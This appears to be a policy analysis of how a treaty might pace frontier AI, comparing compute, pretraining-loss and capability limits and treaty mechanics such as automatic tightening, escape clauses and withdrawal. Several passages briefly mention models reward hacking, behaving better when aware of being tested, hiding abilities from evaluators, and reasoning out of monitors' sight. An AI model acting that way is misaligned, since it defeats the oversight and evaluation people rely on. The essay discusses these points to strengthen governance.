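The disclosure covers most but not all of the year's Claude models. In *backslashN's Shortform* on the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026) called the disclosure really bad news for agreements that depend on verifying compute. Another user replied that the strongest models may well have used more compute, and guessed about 3 × 10^26 FLOP for Claude Fable 5. If that guess is right, a cap of 10^26 FLOP would still have stopped Anthropic's best model in June 2026, though perhaps not a copy of it a year later.

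A fixed compute cap also restricts AI development less over time, because better methods get more capability out of each run. Kaplan still considers compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because developers use so much of it on experiments, synthetic data and later stages of training. A limit on all the compute a developer uses in a year would therefore restrict the developer much more than a limit on its largest run, but inspectors would have to account for every job.

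### Predicting the next word

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed a different unit in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published on 22 November 2026. During pretraining, a model predicts each next token, or piece of text. Its loss is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability it gave the token that came next. A model that always gave the right token a 40% chance would have a loss of 0.92, and one that always gave it 50% would have a loss of 0.69. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, which is 2.5 and 2 in these cases, so a limit on either is also a limit on the other.

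Pachocki wants developers to agree on common limits "based on perplexity and other measurements" and promise not to cross a limit until people's ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour has reached a concrete milestone. He argues that loss sums up broad ability in one number and stays informative after models have mastered the usual tests. It can also give early warning of abilities nobody has tested for yet, and developers can measure it before the later, possibly riskier stages of training.

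Pachocki did not specify the limit, the milestone, or who would check compliance (Abu-Fadel 2026, *OpenAI chief scientist proposes perplexity as a way to limit AI development*). Until someone sets the numbers, the proposal doesn't demand any particular amount of restraint. OpenAI's data show how much the numbers matter. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, find that OpenAI's loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since then, roughly seven times as fast. OpenAI's best internal model in November had a loss of 0.732. If developers agreed never to go below 0.70, OpenAI would reach that limit in about 17 months at the old rate, but in about two and a half months at the new one.

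### Kaplan's three drawbacks

Kaplan calls loss an excellent research tool and shares Pachocki's aim of preventing AI from improving itself without human oversight. But he sees three drawbacks to basing a limit on loss.

One is that loss doesn't register what a model learns from reinforcement learning (RL), the later stage of training that rewards it for solving problems and completing tasks. Kaplan compares OpenAI's published losses with scores on Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's composite capabilities index:

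| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss (lower is better) | Capability score (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A loss limit of 0.89 would have forbidden GPT-4.5 and allowed the more capable o3. The broader evidence supports Kaplan. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that the loss of OpenAI's models hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. Yet Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best scores on its index began to rise almost twice as fast in April 2024, around when developers turned to RL. Caputo (2025) had already warned in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* that laws based on the scale of pretraining might become less effective for this reason.

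Developers could also make their loss look worse with almost no harm to their products. Customers don't pay for good text prediction, so a developer could adjust the end of pretraining or train towards a slightly different goal, and still have an equally strong model after RL. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) give an extreme example in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*. A model that never produced the letter Z would have infinite perplexity, because it would give zero probability to tokens that do occur, but it could still be extremely capable. They think auditors who read the training code would catch this crude trick. It would be harder to decide what counts as cheating if a developer changed its training goal for plausible technical reasons.

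Kaplan also worries that a limit on pretraining alone would push developers towards heavier RL on smaller models, which he considers more dangerous. Anthropic runs thousands of RL environments, and a badly designed reward in one of them can teach a model to chase scores instead of doing what people want. Flawed environments contributed to some of the company's recent incidents. He compares four Claude models in an automated audit, where a lower score means less misaligned behaviour. The smallest, Haiku 5.5, scored 3.19, followed by Sonnet 5.5 at 3.10, Opus 5.5 at 2.79 and Fable 5.2 at 2.67.

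Four models from one company are weak evidence. Kaplan acknowledges that Fable 5.2 also showed the most awareness of being tested, so it may have behaved better just for the auditors. Stronger pretraining also carries a risk, because OpenAI found that as loss falls, models can do more without writing out the reasoning that monitors read. Kaplan replies that the monitoring models would improve too. Pachocki also never proposed to rely on loss alone, so the objections about RL apply mostly to a simpler plan than his.

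Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning and also track a model's overall capability after all its training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is accelerating AI research. Embedded evaluators would test unreleased models, and developers would observe the waiting period Amodei suggested. A capability limit might well stop Anthropic before OpenAI, since Claude Fable 5.2 scores 179.4 on Anthropic's index and GPT-6.2 Astra scores 176.4. That makes Kaplan's preference look less self-serving, although Anthropic tested its own models at their best settings and OpenAI's only at public settings.

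### Measuring what a model can do

Of the three units, measured capability is the closest to the danger. *Frontier Capability Assessments* (Frontier Model Forum, 2025) notes that developers' safety frameworks already use it. A developer that wanted a low score would have to weaken its product or lie to the evaluators.

But nobody can measure a model's final capability until it is finished, and by then somebody may already have copied it. A developer, or the model itself, could also hide an ability during the tests. Tests become less useful once models have mastered the problems with known answers, and *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* suggests then using unsolved ones. Scores on a private index are also hard for outsiders to interpret, and Anthropic's version relies mostly on internal tests, so its scores aren't directly comparable with Epoch AI's.

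| Unit | When a developer knows it | What evaluators need | Main way around it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Before the run | A count of chips and jobs | Better training methods |
| Pretraining loss | During training | The unfinished model and a shared secret text | More RL, or deliberately poor prediction |
| Measured capability | After training | The finished model and hard enough tests | Hiding abilities from the tests |

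Of compute, loss and capability, compute is the easiest to check from outside but the worst guide to danger. An agreement could use compute to decide which training runs inspectors watch, loss to give early warning, and capability to decide what a developer may do with the resulting model.

Even a good unit of measurement doesn't settle how strict a limit should be. More than 1,000 employees of frontier developers signed a letter in favour of pacing, according to AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*. One of them, Dean Ball, says in Mowshowitz's *The Pacing of the Frontier* that the slowdown he has in mind would be temporary and progress would still be much faster than today. Anthropic's best released models gained about 1.9 points a month on its index between June and November 2026. A limit of one point a month would cut that almost in half. A limit of three points would allow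 faster progress than now and bind only if progress sped up beyond that rate, as Ball presumably expects.

### Start small or hold out?

Larsen and colleagues support Pachocki's proposal despite its faults. They think a modest standard would slow developers somewhat, and that the agreement's members could amend it as they learned how companies got around it. The ozone treaties followed this path. The Vienna Convention of 1985 committed its members to research and cooperation but not to cuts in ozone-depleting chemicals. The Montreal Protocol added the first cuts two years later, and in 1990 its members agreed to a complete phase-out. But scientists published the discovery of the Antarctic ozone hole soon after governments signed the convention, so its members might have acted even without it. The climate convention of 1992 copied its design, and the United States joined but refused the binding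 targets that followed.

A weak agreement can also use up the political will that a stronger one would need. The 1963 ban on above-ground nuclear tests ended most of the fallout that had alarmed the public, and demand for a complete ban faded. The United States and the Soviet Union then conducted more tests underground than they had conducted in total before the treaty. Governments took 33 more years to write a complete ban, and it still isn't in force. A president who announces an AI agreement can claim credit at once, and voters have no easy way to tell whether any developer has changed its plans.

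Within two months of the White House accord in September, both sides had cited it as evidence. David Sacks presented it as proof that the companies were already accepting responsibility, while Sam Altman cited it in November as a reason to discuss common limits on loss.

Whether governments should start with a shallow agreement depends on how often shallow agreements deepen. Suppose governments have a 30% chance of agreeing on a deep limit if they insist on one now, and a 90% chance of agreeing on a shallow one. If only the deep limit would prevent a disaster, starting shallow is better only if more than a third of shallow agreements become deep in time to prevent it. The ozone treaties took five years to go from requiring research to requiring a complete phase-out. AI developers might need far less time to pass whatever level of capability the governments feared.

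Finke therefore adapts the Vienna model to AI by putting the restrictions first. Members would accept a limit on compute at once, then spend up to five years working out when it would be safe to raise it. This avoids waiting for scientific agreement before slowing down, but it requires governments to accept the most demanding part first.

### Writing the second step into the first text

A shallow agreement is more likely to deepen if its members can tighten it without a new treaty. The Montreal Protocol required expert assessments at least every four years. It also let a two-thirds majority, representing at least half of the members' consumption, tighten the limits on chemicals it already covered, and those changes bound every member without fresh ratification. An AI agreement would need reviews much more often, perhaps every six months. Neither the United States nor China is likely to let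 other countries outvote it.

Automatic tightening would avoid the need for a vote. To keep pace with a sixfold yearly improvement in methods, a compute cap of 10^26 FLOP would have to fall to about 4 × 10^25 after six months and 1.7 × 10^25 after a year. If the cap fell on this schedule unless both governments agreed otherwise, a government that wanted a looser cap would have to persuade its rival. The WTO's founders used much the same rule to make dispute rulings hard to block.

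Negotiators would anticipate the later cuts and might fight over the schedule as hard as they would have over a strict limit. The schedule could also be badly wrong, because estimates of how fast methods improve range from threefold to sixtyfold a year. If methods improved sixtyfold, a cap that fell sixfold a year would still let developers build models after one year that would take ten times as much compute with today's methods. If methods improved threefold, the same cap would halve what developers could build. Reviews would have to correct the rate, and at some point the cap would fall so low that inspectors couldn't find the clusters it covered.

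Another problem, Larsen and colleagues warn, is that developers would accumulate better methods if a cap stopped them from using such methods but not from discovering them. Thieves could steal these methods, and a developer that broke the limit could use them to return quickly to something close to the old trend. Larsen and colleagues would therefore limit research on pretraining methods as well, which would make the agreement much deeper and harder to verify.

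Verification should start before the limits do, because without it the parties can't tell how much a limit would constrain developers. Suppose negotiators in November had proposed a capability cap of 185 on Anthropic's index. The best released model scored 179.4, so they might have thought the cap left developers about three months of progress at the recent pace. But Anthropic already had an internal model that scored 186.3, which outsiders learned only when Kaplan published the figure in December. Evaluators would also learn from a year of audits which measurements developers could manipulate.

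A government might object that it would be revealing secrets without getting any restraint in return. It could also accept inspections but never agree to the limits. The first agreement could address both problems by setting a date for the limits to begin, provided that inspectors have completed an agreed set of checks in both countries. Each side would then have a reason to let the inspections succeed, or would at least reveal its reluctance by obstructing them.

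The agreement should also let members set stricter rules of their own. If it overrode stricter national rules, it could leave frontier developers with fewer limits than before. Amodei takes a similar position on American law. Mowshowitz quotes him as wanting any federal bill to be mainly a floor that states may exceed.

### A way out for a bad year

Governments will hesitate to accept a strict rule if they can't foresee how much it will burden them. One answer is an escape clause, which lets a member suspend a duty temporarily without leaving the agreement. *The Optimal Design of International Trade Institutions* (Rosendorff and Milner, 2001) models governments that repeatedly set trade barriers without knowing how hard their own industries will press for protection next. If the rules are rigid, a government under extreme pressure breaks them, and cooperation may collapse. If it can instead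 raise its barriers temporarily by accepting a penalty agreed in advance, the agreement lasts longer and is easier to reach. Negotiators can also set stricter rules for ordinary years if they know that one bad year won't destroy the agreement.

The penalty for using an escape clause has to be neither too high nor too low. As an invented example, suppose a member would gain 20 from ignoring the rules in one year out of twenty on average, 5 in three years out of twenty, and almost nothing in the rest. It would lose 10 if the agreement collapsed. Without an escape clause, the member breaks the rules in the first of the worst years, and the agreement has only a 36% chance of lasting twenty years. If the penalty is 8, the member accepts it in the worst years and complies in all the others, and the agreement survives. If the penalty is 3, the member also uses the clause in the years when it would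 gain 5, which brings the total to one year out of five. If the penalty is more than 10, the member would rather break the agreement in the worst years than use the clause.

Trade rules have long included escape clauses. In March 2002 George W. Bush invoked the WTO's safeguard clause to put tariffs of up to 30% on imported steel. The WTO ruled that he had not met the clause's conditions, the European Union prepared to retaliate, and Bush lifted the tariffs in December 2003. Foreign steelmakers had lost sales, but the United States had not gained a permanent advantage in steel, and the rest of the trading system kept working.

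A limit on frontier training is different because a developer keeps the model it trained during the escape. Suppose that, in the numerical example, one year of escape brought a gain of 5 every year from then on. With a discount factor of 0.95, that stream is worth 100. A price below 100 wouldn't deter the member from escaping in an ordinary year, but the member would break the agreement rather than pay more than 10, so no price works. Stored progress makes this worse, since a developer that had spent a year improving its methods under a cap could use all the improvements at once. Anthropic's June essay similarly describes secret cheating as very tempting, because whoever continues while others pause may inherit the lead.

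A member should therefore be able to suspend a duty temporarily only if it gains nothing lasting by doing so. A government might, for example, delay an incident report during a military crisis. It should not be able to suspend inspections for even a month, because a very large site could complete a forbidden run in that time. A safer rule for limits on training or automated research would raise them for both sides on the same day, after one government gave notice that it wanted a higher limit. Inspectors would stay in place. Neither side would get a head start, though the United States would benefit more because it has more hardware. Both would face whatever danger had led them to agree on the limit.

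Leaving altogether raises a similar problem. Finke examined eight arms-control and environmental treaties and found that none specified what would show that its purpose had been achieved. They mostly set out how an unhappy member could leave. New START required a member to give three months' notice and claim that "extraordinary events" had endangered its supreme interests. The nuclear ban treaty requires a year's notice and doesn't let a country leave while it is at war.

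For AI, Finke separates withdrawal from relaxation, which means gradually raising the limit as the world becomes better prepared. A new organisation would propose conditions for relaxation, covering AI that escapes control, catastrophic misuse and damage to society, and members would have to approve them. If they hadn't agreed after five years, they could extend the limit for two more years or let it end. But a government that expected to win the race could block every proposal and wait for the limit to end. Developers could also spend the last year stockpiling chips and methods.

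Finke includes a right to withdraw mainly in case a country outside the agreement begins to catch up, and he would omit it if no outsider could. But a superpower can withdraw whatever the text says, so a clause that makes it give notice and keep the inspectors until the last day protects its rival better than no clause. With notice, both would start to race at the same time. A temporary exit without notice would be more dangerous, because only one of them would be racing.
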